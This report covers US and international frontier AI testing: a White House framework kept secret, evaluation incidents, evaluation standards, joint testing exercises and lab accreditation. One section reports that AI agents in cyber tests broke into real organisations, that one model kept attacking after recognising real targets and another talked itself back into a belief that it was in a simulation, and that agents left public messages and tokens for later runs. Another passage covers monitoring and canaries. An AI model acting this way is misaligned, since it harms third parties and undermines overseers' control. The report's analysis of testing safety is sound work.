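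The order rules out using this section to create a mandatory licence. The scheme could therefore miss dangerous models if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria are too narrow or if 30 days is too short, according to the Congressional Research Service. The order also provides no new funding. The framework leaves out some open models, according to the headline of *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). Cheap models are usually less capable, but nobody can recall a model's weights once its developer has published them.

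Another weakness is that a review shortly before release would come too late for risks that emerge while a company is still developing its system. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), from Britain's AISI, argues that risks now emerge this early.

How voluntary the scheme is in practice is also debatable, because a company that can legally refuse a government request may still decide that refusing is unwise. The Congressional Research Service notes that the administration has separately required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. In September 2026 the Office of the National Cyber Director reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their new models from AISI until American authorities had tested them. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, a senior official told Politico that this had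 been "our policy with every new frontier model".

### The unpublished framework

On 3 August 2026 the White House said that it had finished the framework, but it would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). Neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results of a review or disclose that one took place. Some companies disclose their reviews anyway. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company had submitted its Astra model, and he called the process "productive" (CBS News).

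Protect Democracy, an American non-profit, sued four federal bodies on 1 September to obtain the framework under the Freedom of Information Act. They reached an agreement that month, but the government then declined to release the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. On 30 October the government told Protect Democracy that it was withholding all 30 records it had found, totalling 60 pages. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) found no court ruling on the refusal by 6 November, and the framework remained unpublished.

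The government had to supply a list describing the records it was withholding. According to the list, the framework is a seven-page document dated 31 July. Another 28 records are messages to AI companies, sent between 25 June and 17 September, that identify trusted partners for early access to a covered model. So officials were apparently choosing partners more than a month before they finished the framework. The government also said the partners' names came from confidential customer lists, which suggests a hospital or power company has a better chance of early access if it already buys from the developer.

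### Who checks the NSA?

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Mingyan Liu, 2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. If the benchmark is badly designed, no outside expert can notice. Several departments help build the benchmark, and the director has to consult other officials, but all of them belong to the same administration, and the director makes the final decision.

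Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, made the related complaint that developers can refuse to hand over a model but can't reject the label or contest the secret test behind it. The order attaches no duty to the label, so the immediate harm seems small, but it could grow if customers, insurers or a later law began to treat covered models differently.

Liu proposes that the Department of Defense appoint federally funded research and development centres as outside assessors. These centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, are non-profit laboratories that work for the government under long-term contracts. They would examine the models, but cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision. Liu also proposes that NIST consult the NSA and CISA and then publish criteria, based on what an organisation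 does, for becoming a trusted partner.

The laboratories already have secure buildings and suitable staff. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from AI developers. Their independence from the government is less convincing, because they rely on federal contracts and already have relationships with the agencies that run the benchmark, which Liu counts as an advantage. They might catch a technical error in the NSA's work but hesitate to challenge a decision that its director cared about. An extra assessor would also use up some of the 30 days. The proposal for published criteria has fewer drawbacks and would be easier to adopt.

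On 3 December 2026 the White House said that companies in its AI accord had agreed to hire an external auditor to monitor model safety by the end of the year. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic as attending the meeting. These auditors may find faults in the companies' work, but they will not review the NSA's benchmark, and the companies will be their clients.

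### How much needs to be secret

The government says that releasing the records could cause "grave damage to national security". It also cites the confidentiality of companies' commercial information, the privacy of advice to the president and a 2015 law on sharing cyber security information. TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* quotes a White House spokesperson as saying that even unclassified material was not something "we are going to broadcast".

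The reasons for keeping AISI's tasks private also apply to the NSA's test questions. Publishing the questions could also show attackers which techniques the agency considers most dangerous. There is a reasonable case for hiding the exact threshold too, because a developer that knew it might make its model score just below it.

These arguments are much weaker for the rules of the scheme. A hacker would probably gain little from knowing the legal basis for the reviews, how a company applies or what makes an organisation a trusted partner. The government could in principle black out the sensitive passages and release the rest, but it told Protect Democracy that no part of any record could reasonably be separated from the sensitive material. AISI has published its general procedure for years while keeping its dangerous tasks private, so at least one country has managed to separate the two.

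Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, makes a stronger version of Protect Democracy's case, arguing that the executive branch now chooses which companies can release products and which customers get them, without oversight from Congress. The order gives officials a say in who gets early access, but not the power to choose which companies can release products. Early access is valuable to the companies they pick, and without published criteria, outsiders can't check whether officials pick fairly.

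### Tests that reached real systems

Testers who remove a model's safeguards and tell it to attack a target have to make sure it attacks nothing else. In the summer of 2026, developers, a private firm and a government institute all failed to do this.

During OpenAI's own testing, its models broke into Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its cyber test runs. It reported in late July that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three real organisations, according to Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026). Irregular had supplied the test site, which was meant to be offline but was connected to the internet because of a configuration error. In August OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the same error had affected tests of its models. In one test, the target's made-up name happened to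 match that of a real website, so the model attacked that website and used login details it found there.

The agents at Irregular were told in their prompts that they had no internet access. They did have it, but had good reason to treat whatever they found as part of the exercise. A safe site therefore needs a technical barrier to the internet that staff check from the inside before a run. Imaginary targets should also have names that cannot exist on the public internet, which would have protected the website even with the connection open.

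Testers also cannot rely on a model to stop when it notices a mistake. Anthropic found that three of its models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached real systems and continued the attack. Mythos 5 noted that its actions would be a real attack, then reasoned itself back into believing it was in a simulation. Only the newest, an unreleased research model, stopped by itself, and it had already gone further than Anthropic wanted. Newer models may be getting better at this, but three cases are too few to establish a trend.

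AISI's incident, in which agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations, had a different cause. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. The prompt listed the networks they could attack and some systems they had to leave alone, but not what they could do on the open internet. AISI already had detailed network controls in all its other evaluations. It admitted that it had considered the risk acceptable with earlier models and had not reconsidered quickly enough as models improved.

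Unsanctioned actions occurred in nine of 43 runs with Mythos 5, or about one in five, compared with one of 35 runs with GPT-5.6 Sol. Permission to use the internet should therefore depend on the model as well as the exercise, and testers should review it whenever they receive a more capable model.

A complete ban on internet access would be safer, but it would make the test less realistic and could hide what a model can do. NIST, the NSA and CISA recommended a compromise in October, which limits network addresses and sends any permitted traffic through a monitored gateway. Their guidance also advises testers to use each machine only once where possible, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

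Agents in separate runs at AISI also helped one another, a problem that single-use machines would only partly have solved. One agent left public messages on GitHub, a site for sharing code, offering to collaborate and explaining how to reuse its accounts, and later agents found the messages. GPT-5.6 Sol used an access token that an agent running another company's model had left in public. Wiping a test machine doesn't remove what an agent has put on somebody else's website, so testers also have to search for it and cancel any accounts or passwords before the next run.

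AISI stopped all the affected runs within about an hour of the alarm on 28 July, but the behaviour had begun on 25 July. The live monitoring it has since added could have stopped the agents days earlier. The American guidance goes further and recommends a policy for shutting down agents if the monitoring fails or somebody tampers with it. It also suggests "canaries", decoys that raise an alarm when an agent goes somewhere it shouldn't.

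A test site must also guard against theft. If it holds the weights of an unreleased model, it needs the same protection as the developer's data centre. Under the guidance, operators should pay particular attention to any channel through which an agent could copy weights. The agents at AISI did not try to break out of their isolated machines or attack the institute's other systems, so the incident did not test their isolation.

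After an incident, testers need to preserve the records, warn the people affected and find out what went wrong. AISI told GitHub about its incident before publishing an account of it, and planned an independent review by METR, a private institute. Outside review is especially useful for a government body, which would otherwise investigate itself. The American guidance also recommends restarting work only when senior leaders are satisfied with the risk.

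AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations while it rebuilt its controls with help from the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber defence agency. It resumed most of its work at the end of September, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). During the two-month pause, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. AISI had no pre-release access to Mythos 5.1 anyway, but a country that depends on one test site should expect to miss some models whenever that site closes.

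## From test methods to standards, at home and between countries

A country whose test site closes could use another country's results, provided two laboratories testing the same model get the same answer. In autumn 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes each gave Meta's Llama 3.1 405B the same set of school arithmetic problems. The American institute scored the model at 96.4% and the Singaporean one at 89.9%. The institutes had to share their code and read one another's records to find out why the scores differed.

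Older industries use standards to prevent such surprises, and a standard usually begins as one laboratory's method. For a kettle's leakage current, engineers first define what they are measuring: the current that would flow through somebody touching the casing. They write a protocol that fixes the supply voltage and the circuit that represents a human body. They repeat the measurement to see how much it varies, and other laboratories follow the same protocol to see whether they get similar results. Somebody also has to show that the measured current predicts injury. Finally, a committee of manufacturers, laboratories and officials adopts the method as a standard.

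AI evaluators have started on all of these steps but have made much more progress in writing protocols than in showing that their scores predict anything. Governments do much of the joint work through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. The group began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and changed its name around the time of a San Diego meeting, when the UK became its coordinator, according to Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation*.

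### Deciding what to measure

Evaluators call the thing they want to measure a construct. It might be a model's ability to answer graduate-level science questions, or how carefully an agent handles private data. A test has construct validity if its score reflects that thing and little else. In its guide for private assessors, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks them to define the construct before they test, list what it leaves out and measure its parts separately.

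An agent can pass a safety test because it is incompetent. In 2025 members of the network tested whether agents would leak sensitive information, and one agent passed about eight percentage points more often in Farsi than in English. In Seah, Zheng and colleagues' *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), the Canadian reviewers say they think this happened because the agent was worse at following malicious instructions written in Farsi. They saw many more failed tool calls in that language, and they expect agents to become less safe in Farsi as they get better at it.

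A national body's secret knowledge helps at this step when the construct concerns weapons or espionage, but a bank may know more than the national body about an agent that handles customers' bank details.

### Writing the protocol

Under the network's guide, laboratories should always score answers by the same rules, but they can vary the prompts to measure each model's best performance. They must not tune those prompts on the questions that produce the final score. As a starting point, the guide suggests exploring with two to five questions, tuning on 70–80% of the set and keeping 20–30% for the final measurement.

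This advice would leave a small benchmark with too few questions for a precise final score. Out of 40, only 8 to 12 would remain, and a model that got 6 out of 12 right could have a true success rate anywhere from about 25% to 75%. According to the guide, the percentages are only a rule of thumb, and the absolute number of tuning questions usually matters more. An assessor with few questions would do better to tune on separate, similar tasks, as AISI does.

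A protocol also has to record details that look trivial, such as the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are. Answers can vary even at a temperature of zero, for example because of how the provider's computers process requests in batches. The protocol has to name the company hosting the model too, because hosts may set different limits on how much text the same model can read, or compress its weights to save memory.

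Software can specify many of these details. In 2024, AISI released Inspect, a free tool for running evaluations. An Inspect test has three main parts: a dataset of questions, a "solver" that puts them to the model and a "scorer" that marks the answers. A laboratory that receives these files can run the protocol directly, so it has much less to interpret than it would with a written description. Inspect also handles errors, keeps logs and comes with many public benchmarks. The network's guide recommends it alongside Moonshot, a similar tool from Singapore's AI Verify Foundation.

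Inspect is probably the closest thing AI evaluation has to a common standard, although no committee adopted it. Two laboratories that use it can still choose different prompts or token limits.

### What happened when countries compared results

The 2024 exercise was the network's first. International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* gives the scores for arithmetic (the GSM8K benchmark) and for SQuAD2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer:

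| Institute | GSM8K (%) | SQuAD2.0 (F1 score) | Prompting on SQuAD2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 96.2 (89.9 before corrections) | 77.5 | Four examples, basic instructions |
| UK | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 73.3 ± 0.4 | No examples, basic instructions |
| US | 96.4 ± 0.5 | 82.7 ± 0.3 | No examples, step-by-step reasoning, detailed instructions |

The gap in arithmetic scores came from different limits on the length of the model's reasoning and from the software that extracts the final answer from its output. After the institutes corrected this, their scores were within 1.6 points of one another.

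The reading scores differed because the institutes had prompted the model in different ways to see how much prompting mattered. The standard deviation of the three scores is about 4.7 points, more than ten times the uncertainty that the British and American institutes reported for their own scores. So one laboratory's reported margin of error can be far too small to cover the score another competent laboratory would get.

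The second exercise, which members completed by February 2025, tested safeguards in ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how members tested two models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, with more than 6,000 newly translated prompts about crime, privacy, intellectual property and jailbreaking. On average, human reviewers found 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Results in other languages were generally slightly worse than in English, but stayed within about 10–15%.

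Some large gaps do not show up in the averages. In the Japanese institute's own tests, attacks that insert malicious instructions into a prompt succeeded against one model 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English.

Some differences came from the translations. One prompt, a request to "forge" handwriting in English, used a neutral word for copying in Malay. Others came from national law. A prompt that used T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* to test respect for copyright did not work for the Cantonese answers, because Canadian reviewers judged them and the poem's copyright had expired in Canada in 2016. Reviewers also disagreed about how much detail makes an answer harmful, but more than 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages reflected real differences in what the models wrote.

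Another AI model judged the same answers and was too lenient. In one Japanese set of 400 prompts, human reviewers found 81 of the first model's answers unacceptable, and the AI judge missed 40 of them. For the second model, it missed 19 of 30. The second model's acceptability rate was 7.5 percentage points higher than the first's by the judge's verdicts, but almost 13 points higher by the reviewers'. The reviewers could see the judge's verdicts as they worked, which may have made the two agree more.

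For the third exercise, on agents, members kept those verdicts off the reviewers' main sheet. They tested whether two agents would help with fraud or leak data, using 156 tasks in each of nine languages. They added Hindi and dropped Cantonese and Malay. Seah and colleagues report average pass rates of about 46% and 23%. Two AI judges disagreed with the human reviewers in 15–41% of cases, depending on the judge and the language. With 156 tasks, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about eight points either way, so many of the differences between languages could be due to chance.

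In the cyber strand of the same exercise, the UK, the EU AI Office and Australia first ran the same baseline to check that their set-ups matched, then each varied different settings. They used two open models and two sets of capture-the-flag tasks, 40 from Cybench and 79 from Intercode. The choice of benchmark affected the success rate more than any setting did. A higher temperature lowered one model's performance and made little difference to the other's. Uncertainty fell over the first five runs of each task and then levelled off, so the usual ten runs added little precision beyond five.

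Repeating a test can't reveal a mistake that is present in every run. The instructions for one task gave the wrong file name, "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py", which caused four out of ten attempts to fail. Both models failed another task every time, apparently because the agent could not download a file from the internet. A keyword search found signs of such faults in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. A better agent might have worked around them, but a laboratory that looked only at the scores would have attributed the failures to the models.

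These exercises involved less replication than a reader might expect from the number of participating countries. In the language tests, Singapore ran the models for everybody, and most other members only judged the answers. Japan and Australia each repeated the runs in one language. The US, which helped lead the first exercise, is not listed as a participant in the other two.

Organising comparisons is still one of the best uses of a national body. Private assessors compete for clients, so they have little reason to show one another their code. By contrast, the three institutes met every week in 2024 and debugged their tests together.

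### Does the score predict anything?

A laboratory that tests kettles can compare leakage currents with medical evidence on electric shock. AI evaluators have little equivalent evidence, and none of the network's three joint exercises compared test scores with the models' later behaviour in real use. Agents also sometimes recognised that a test was artificial. One created a fake identity as instructed, then added advice to use "such simulations" responsibly.

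A score can also fail to predict performance because the answers were in the model's training data. NIST's new testing platform, AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), keeps its data secret to avoid this. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) Overview & Road Map* (2026), dated 24 July, describes two kinds of participant. Data providers supply an original dataset and a task, and find out how well leading models perform on it. Model providers submit a model and find out how it compares with others. Neither group sees the other's material, and NIST publishes the scores with measures of uncertainty. Secrecy also lets organisations contribute data they could not make public.

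AITE opened with three tests and results for one model, and NIST plans to expand it in four phases towards hundreds of tests. NIST's *FAQs* list the initial subjects as quantum dots (tiny semiconductor structures), genomics and events in videos. These tests chiefly measure usefulness in science and industry, so they provide little evidence of whether a frontier model is dangerous. NIST also warns that a model's results on AITE may not carry over to new data and tasks, and that a good score is not an endorsement.

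A public agency is well placed to keep such data, because it doesn't sell models and has long experience of measurement. But hiding the data makes it harder for outsiders to check the test for mistakes. Outsiders could find the wrong file name in the cyber task because they could read the task. Participants in AITE have to trust NIST to find its own mistakes. NIST could reduce this problem by letting a few outside experts inspect the questions under a confidentiality agreement and publishing old questions once it stops using them.

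Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) argue in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that a finding should apply only to the version, uses and conditions that the assessor examined. On this view, a developer that updates its model needs a new review, and a hospital can't rely on a test of the same model in a bank. This is sensible for consequential uses, but reviewing every small update would be very expensive, so somebody has to define which changes require a new review.

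### Getting to a committee

Most official documents on AI testing are still voluntary guidance, often in draft. CAISI published a draft on automated benchmarks, NIST AI 800-2, in January 2026, and the network based much of its own guide on that draft. The draft is mainly for technical staff who run tests, but CAISI also hopes that buyers of AI systems will use it to judge the results.

Its work on agents began with requests for advice. CAISI asked the public about security risks from agents, and NIST's cybersecurity centre issued a concept paper on them, according to The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026). The January draft also covers agents, but only in automated benchmark tests. After meeting in Seoul in 2026, the network's members planned to work on agents next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

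European standards matter more in law. Under the AI Act, a company that follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirement. The European Commission asked two standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The organisations missed their original deadline of April 2025, and their first public consultation on a draft, which covered quality management, began only that October. The EU has since postponed the duties that these standards are supposed to support.

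Developers of frontier models can instead follow the EU's code of practice. It requires their evaluations to have internal validity (the score reflects the model and not a fault in the test) and external validity (the result holds outside the laboratory), and to be reproducible. These are the right requirements, but the code doesn't set out how a laboratory can meet them. Under the code, developers should also model risks with "state of the art" methods. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out that the code doesn't define this term and that experts have not agreed on which methods qualify. Methods from nuclear power and aviation assume that engineers can list in advance most of the ways a system might fail, which nobody can yet do for a general-purpose model.

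A national body can bring test results, reference data and staff to a standards committee. It should not control the committee's decisions, because the companies and assessors that use a method often know where it fails. Governments might also each write their own standards, and Marta Granados Hernández warns in her article for CEPA that companies could then face a patchwork of overlapping tests.

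### What a small country gains

Sharing tests can help institutes find errors in their own results. Singapore's institute had underestimated the model's arithmetic score by more than six points, and it learned why by comparing code with the British and American institutes. A laboratory working alone could have published the lower score without noticing the error.

Sharing also saves work. Each language in the agent exercise needed 156 tasks and 132 simulated tools, which members could adapt from a common English set instead of creating their own. A country without much computing power can contribute people who speak its language, as Kenya did for Kiswahili. Kenya also wrote ten fraud tasks for everybody to use.

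Smaller groups can go further on a subject they care about. Singapore AISI and Korea AISI (2026) followed the third exercise with a joint study of how agents leak data during 12 routine tasks, such as setting up accounts for a new employee. Singapore also brought together participants from 14 Asia-Pacific countries to attack AI applications in English and regional languages, according to Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

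Each country has to do some of the work itself. In Kiswahili, the two models in the language exercise differed by up to 31 percentage points on some kinds of harm, and a Kenyan ministry choosing between them would not have learned this from the English results. A country also has to check answers against its own laws and test the systems that its hospitals and banks use, and it needs a few people who can read a foreign evaluation critically.

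With so little money, the choice of what to test matters a lot. France's institute suggests starting with the decision that a test will inform and asking which results would change it. It also suggests running cheap tests first and deeper ones only if those find something. Testing in this order has the same risk of missing problems as AISI's tiers of testing.

Membership doesn't guarantee access to the newest models either. The joint exercises have mostly used open models, and a small country has little to bargain with when it asks for unreleased ones.

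### Are standards coming too early?

One objection to writing standards now is that they would freeze immature methods. In the cyber exercise, for example, raising an agent's budget from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens produced almost no extra successes, so a committee in 2025 could reasonably have written 2.5 million into a standard. But AISI found that larger budgets did matter by 2026, so assessors who followed the standard would have underestimated newer models. Seah and colleagues had warned that their result might not hold for more capable models.

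A standard written today might also cover the wrong tests. The network's guide covers automated tests but leaves out red teaming, uplift studies and the special problems of agents, which are central to judging whether a frontier model is dangerous. It warns that automation can lead evaluators to test whatever a machine can easily mark. If customers start asking for the standard tests because they are standard, assessors will have less reason to develop better ones.

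The case for early standards is that nobody can compare assessors without them. Three government institutes with no client to please tested the same model and got reading scores ranging from 73.3 to 82.7. A commercial assessor could choose the prompt that suits the developer paying it, and a buyer who saw only the score would not know. An accreditation body would also struggle to judge an assessor's work without an agreed method to check it against.

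Token budgets, prompts and question sets need frequent revision, so it helps to separate them from the parts of a method that last longer, such as the duty to report them. A standard could require every assessor to state the model version, the host, the prompts, the token budget, the scoring rules and the number of runs, and to keep full logs. This requirement would have made Singapore's error easy to trace without forcing any institute to use a particular token budget.

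NIST is also trying a more flexible approach. Its draft AI 200-2, open for comment until October 2026, gives organisations a four-stage method for building their own evaluations, as ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) reports. This suits a hospital that wants to know whether a system works on the hospital's own records. But two hospitals that build different tests can't compare their scores. They would still need some shared questions, which somebody would have to replace before models learned the answers.

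## How assessors are accredited, step by step

Two hospitals that share test questions can compare their scores only if competent people ran both tests, and a hospital cannot easily judge that. In older industries, accreditation bodies assess the testers' competence. NIST runs one such body, the National Voluntary Laboratory Accreditation Program (NVLAP), which accredits laboratories that test carpets, voting machines, cryptographic software and much else. NIST's *General Application for New Laboratories* (2026), revised in July, lists no NVLAP programme for AI.

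NVLAP publishes its whole procedure in *National Voluntary Laboratory Accreditation Program (NVLAP) Procedures and General Requirements* (Leaman and Hackett, 2020). A laboratory that tests AI models would probably go through something similar.

### From application to certificate

Before a laboratory can apply, NVLAP needs a programme for its field. A law can require one, or somebody can request one by naming the test methods, estimating how many laboratories would apply and explaining who needs them. NVLAP then consults the public. Naming the test methods would be awkward for an AI programme, because most of them are still drafts.

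A laboratory applies for accreditation to perform a list of specific tests, called its scope. An AI laboratory, for example, might apply to run capture-the-flag tasks by a named method. The laboratory must also state who owns it, submit its management documents and nominate "approved signatories", the people who are responsible for the technical content of its reports.

NVLAP accredits manufacturers' in-house laboratories as well as independent ones, so under similar rules an AI developer's own testing team could qualify. A government that wants only outside assessors has to add that requirement itself.

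The document review comes next. NVLAP chooses an expert whose experience matches the scope, and the laboratory can object if that person has a conflict of interest. The expert compares the laboratory's documents with the requirements and lists the "nonconformities", the places where they fall short. NVLAP can insist on corrections before anyone visits. For firms that want to certify how companies manage AI, India's accreditor, NABCB, uses a checklist called the *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026). The applicant fills in one column and NABCB's team completes the rest. The AI-specific requirements are in red.

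The visit normally takes one to five days. The experts interview staff, inspect equipment, read old records and watch people carry out tests. In an AI laboratory they might watch an engineer set up an agent, run a task and decide whether the transcript shows cheating. When the applicant is a certification firm, the accreditor observes it auditing a real client. At the end the experts hand over a written report. The laboratory then has 30 days to explain the cause of each nonconformity and show that it has fixed it, or to submit a plan for doing so.

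The head of NVLAP decides whether to accredit the laboratory after reviewing this evidence and any proficiency test results. A laboratory can't get its first accreditation while any nonconformity remains. An accredited laboratory receives a certificate and a list of the tests its accreditation covers. It may call itself "accredited" but not "certified", and any report that mentions the accreditation must include a warning to clients not to present it as government approval of their product.

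A report can carry NVLAP's symbol even if only some of its results come from accredited tests. The laboratory must mark the other results and put a notice at the beginning of the report. A similar rule for AI would let an assessor put the symbol on a report that combines one accredited cyber test with ten unaccredited ones, and a hurried buyer might notice only the symbol.

NVLAP visits again during the first year and then every two years, and it can also visit unannounced. The laboratory must report major changes, including the loss of key staff, within 30 days. AI models can improve a lot in the two years between visits. AISI estimated in 2025 that the length of the cyber tasks models can complete doubles every eight months, and at that rate it would grow eightfold between visits.

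If a laboratory persistently breaks the rules, NVLAP can suspend its accreditation until the laboratory fixes the problem, or revoke it for some or all of its tests. NVLAP publishes both decisions on its website. A laboratory has 30 days to appeal a proposed revocation, and an appeal to the director of NIST puts the decision on hold. After revocation, the laboratory can apply again from the beginning.

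### Which standard governs whom

Accreditors in different countries follow much the same steps because they work from the same standards. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish these jointly. Each one applies to a different kind of organisation:

| Standard | Who has to meet it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17011 | Accreditation bodies | Competence, consistency and impartiality when they assess others |
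| ISO/IEC 17025 | Testing and calibration laboratories | Technical competence, management and valid results |
| ISO/IEC 17043 | Organisers of proficiency tests | Competence, impartiality and consistent operation |
| ISO/IEC 17020 | Inspection bodies | The same qualities in organisations that inspect |
| ISO/IEC 17021-1 | Firms that certify management systems | The same qualities in organisations that certify others |
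| ISO/IEC 42006 | Firms that certify AI management systems | Extra requirements for AI, on top of 17021-1 |
| ISO/IEC 17024 | Organisations that certify individuals | How they run their certification schemes |

The only one of these standards written for AI is ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025 (ISO, 2025). It applies to firms that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how an organisation should manage its development and use of AI. This work requires technical, legal, ethical and auditing skills and knowledge of the client's industry. ICAEW's *New standard for firms certifying AI management systems* notes that one person rarely has them all.

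A laboratory that measures whether a model can break into a network does a different job, and the natural standard for it is ISO/IEC 17025, which covers testing of every kind. Accreditation under 17025 would show that the laboratory can carry out a method properly. Kalkar and colleagues argue that this doesn't establish that the method supports the conclusions people draw from it. They recommend reviewing the evidence for a whole technique, as forensic science does, including what it can detect and under which conditions. Without such a review, an accreditor could approve many laboratories that all competently run the same misleading test.

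### A proficiency test with numbers

An expert who reads a laboratory's manuals and watches its staff for a few days still doesn't know whether its answers are right. A proficiency test checks the answers. An organiser gives several laboratories the same item to test and calculates a z-score for each:

z = (reported value − reference value) / standard deviation

The standard deviation is the spread the organiser would accept among competent laboratories. By convention, a z-score between −2 and 2 is satisfactory, a score beyond 3 in either direction is unsatisfactory, and anything in between is questionable.

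Suppose an organiser sends out a model and 40 tasks and asks each laboratory to run every task ten times. The reference pass rate is 40% and the standard deviation is 5 percentage points. One laboratory reports 212 successes in 400 attempts, or 53%. Its z-score is (53 − 40) / 5 = 2.6, which is rated questionable. If the results of competent laboratories followed a bell curve with that spread, about 1% of them would be at least this far from the reference.

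Random variation between runs cannot explain the laboratory's 13-point gap. If the model's true pass rate on these tasks is 40%, a score from 400 independent attempts has a standard deviation of at most about 2.4 points. The laboratory probably did something differently, such as using another prompt, allowing more tokens or accepting wrong answers as correct. It should find out what, though a questionable score does not by itself count as a failure. When a laboratory fails a proficiency test, NVLAP treats the failure like any other nonconformity and gives the laboratory 30 days to respond. Missing a scheduled test also counts as a failure.

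An outlying result is harder to interpret for an AI model than for a kettle, because the laboratory that reported 53% may be better at elicitation than whoever set the reference value. Its result would then be the more useful one, even though its z-score would make the work look careless.

An organiser could prevent this by fixing the prompts, tools and token budget, but the test would show only whether a laboratory can follow instructions. Alternatively, the organiser could give the laboratory 300 transcripts, 15 of them containing known cheating, and count how many of the 15 it finds. This would test an important skill in AI evaluation without anyone having to estimate the model's true ability.

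The choice of standard deviation can also decide who passes. In the 2024 joint exercise, Singapore's institute at first scored Llama 3.1 at 89.9% on arithmetic, while the three institutes' final scores averaged 95.8%. With a standard deviation of 5 points, Singapore's first score has a z-score of −1.2, so the mistake goes unnoticed. The z-score is about −3 with a standard deviation of 2 points, and −5.9 with 1 point.

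Organisers sometimes calculate the standard deviation from the participants' own results, but this works badly in small groups because one very wrong answer also increases the standard deviation. With three laboratories and the ordinary formulas for mean and standard deviation, no z-score can exceed 1.15, however bad the mistake. A score above 3 requires at least 11 laboratories, and the international network of AI institutes has ten members. Statistical methods that give less weight to outliers help, but not much when there are only three results.

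### Reference values that expire

The organiser of an electrical test can keep the same reference resistor for years, but AI developers update their models and withdraw old ones. Suppose an update raises a model's true pass rate from 40% to 50% halfway through a proficiency test. A laboratory that tests the new version and reports 52% is two points off the true rate, but its z-score against the old reference is 2.4. If the developer then retires the old version, nobody can repeat the measurement to resolve the disagreement.

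Company audits have the same problem. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) warns that changes to a model, the surrounding software or users' behaviour can make an audit's conclusions misleading within days or weeks. It calls for findings to lapse automatically when the conditions behind them change. Reference values could expire in the same way.

Open-weight models are the obvious solution because an organiser can store the files and send every laboratory an identical copy, though it would also have to specify how to host the model. A laboratory that tests a two-year-old open model well may still struggle with the newest agents. The tasks also become less useful over time and have to be replaced, and several trusted laboratories have to establish a new reference value for each new set.

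Kalkar and colleagues suggest hiding proficiency tests among an assessor's ordinary jobs, where feasible, so that the assessor can't make a special effort on them. For frontier models, this would probably require a developer's help, since an assessor normally knows whose model it is testing.

NVLAP also requires cryptography laboratories to submit a minimum number of product test reports to demonstrate continuing proficiency, which is the subject of a bulletin in NIST's *NVLAP Handbooks and Lab Bulletins*. The number of reports shows that the staff are in practice, but it is weaker evidence than comparing a laboratory's results with a known answer. A similar minimum for AI assessors might also exclude good small laboratories, because there are few frontier developers to work for.

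### Taking an accreditation abroad

An accreditation can be accepted in other countries through mutual recognition. Accreditation bodies evaluate one another, and those that pass agree to treat each other's accreditations as equivalent. IAAC, the regional group for the Americas, describes these peer evaluations as the basis of the arrangement, since they test whether each body is impartial and technically competent.

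Two global organisations, the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC) and the International Accreditation Forum (IAF), ran separate arrangements until they merged on 1 January 2026 to form the Global Accreditation Cooperation. According to IAF (2026), one arrangement will now cover the work of both. UKAS, the United Kingdom Accreditation Service, describes the principle as "accredited once, accepted everywhere".

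Using assessors accredited abroad could save a small country a lot of money. For example, a ministry in Nairobi could hire an AI laboratory accredited in another country without setting up an accreditor of its own. The ministry would still have to check that the laboratory's scope of accreditation covered tests in Kiswahili.

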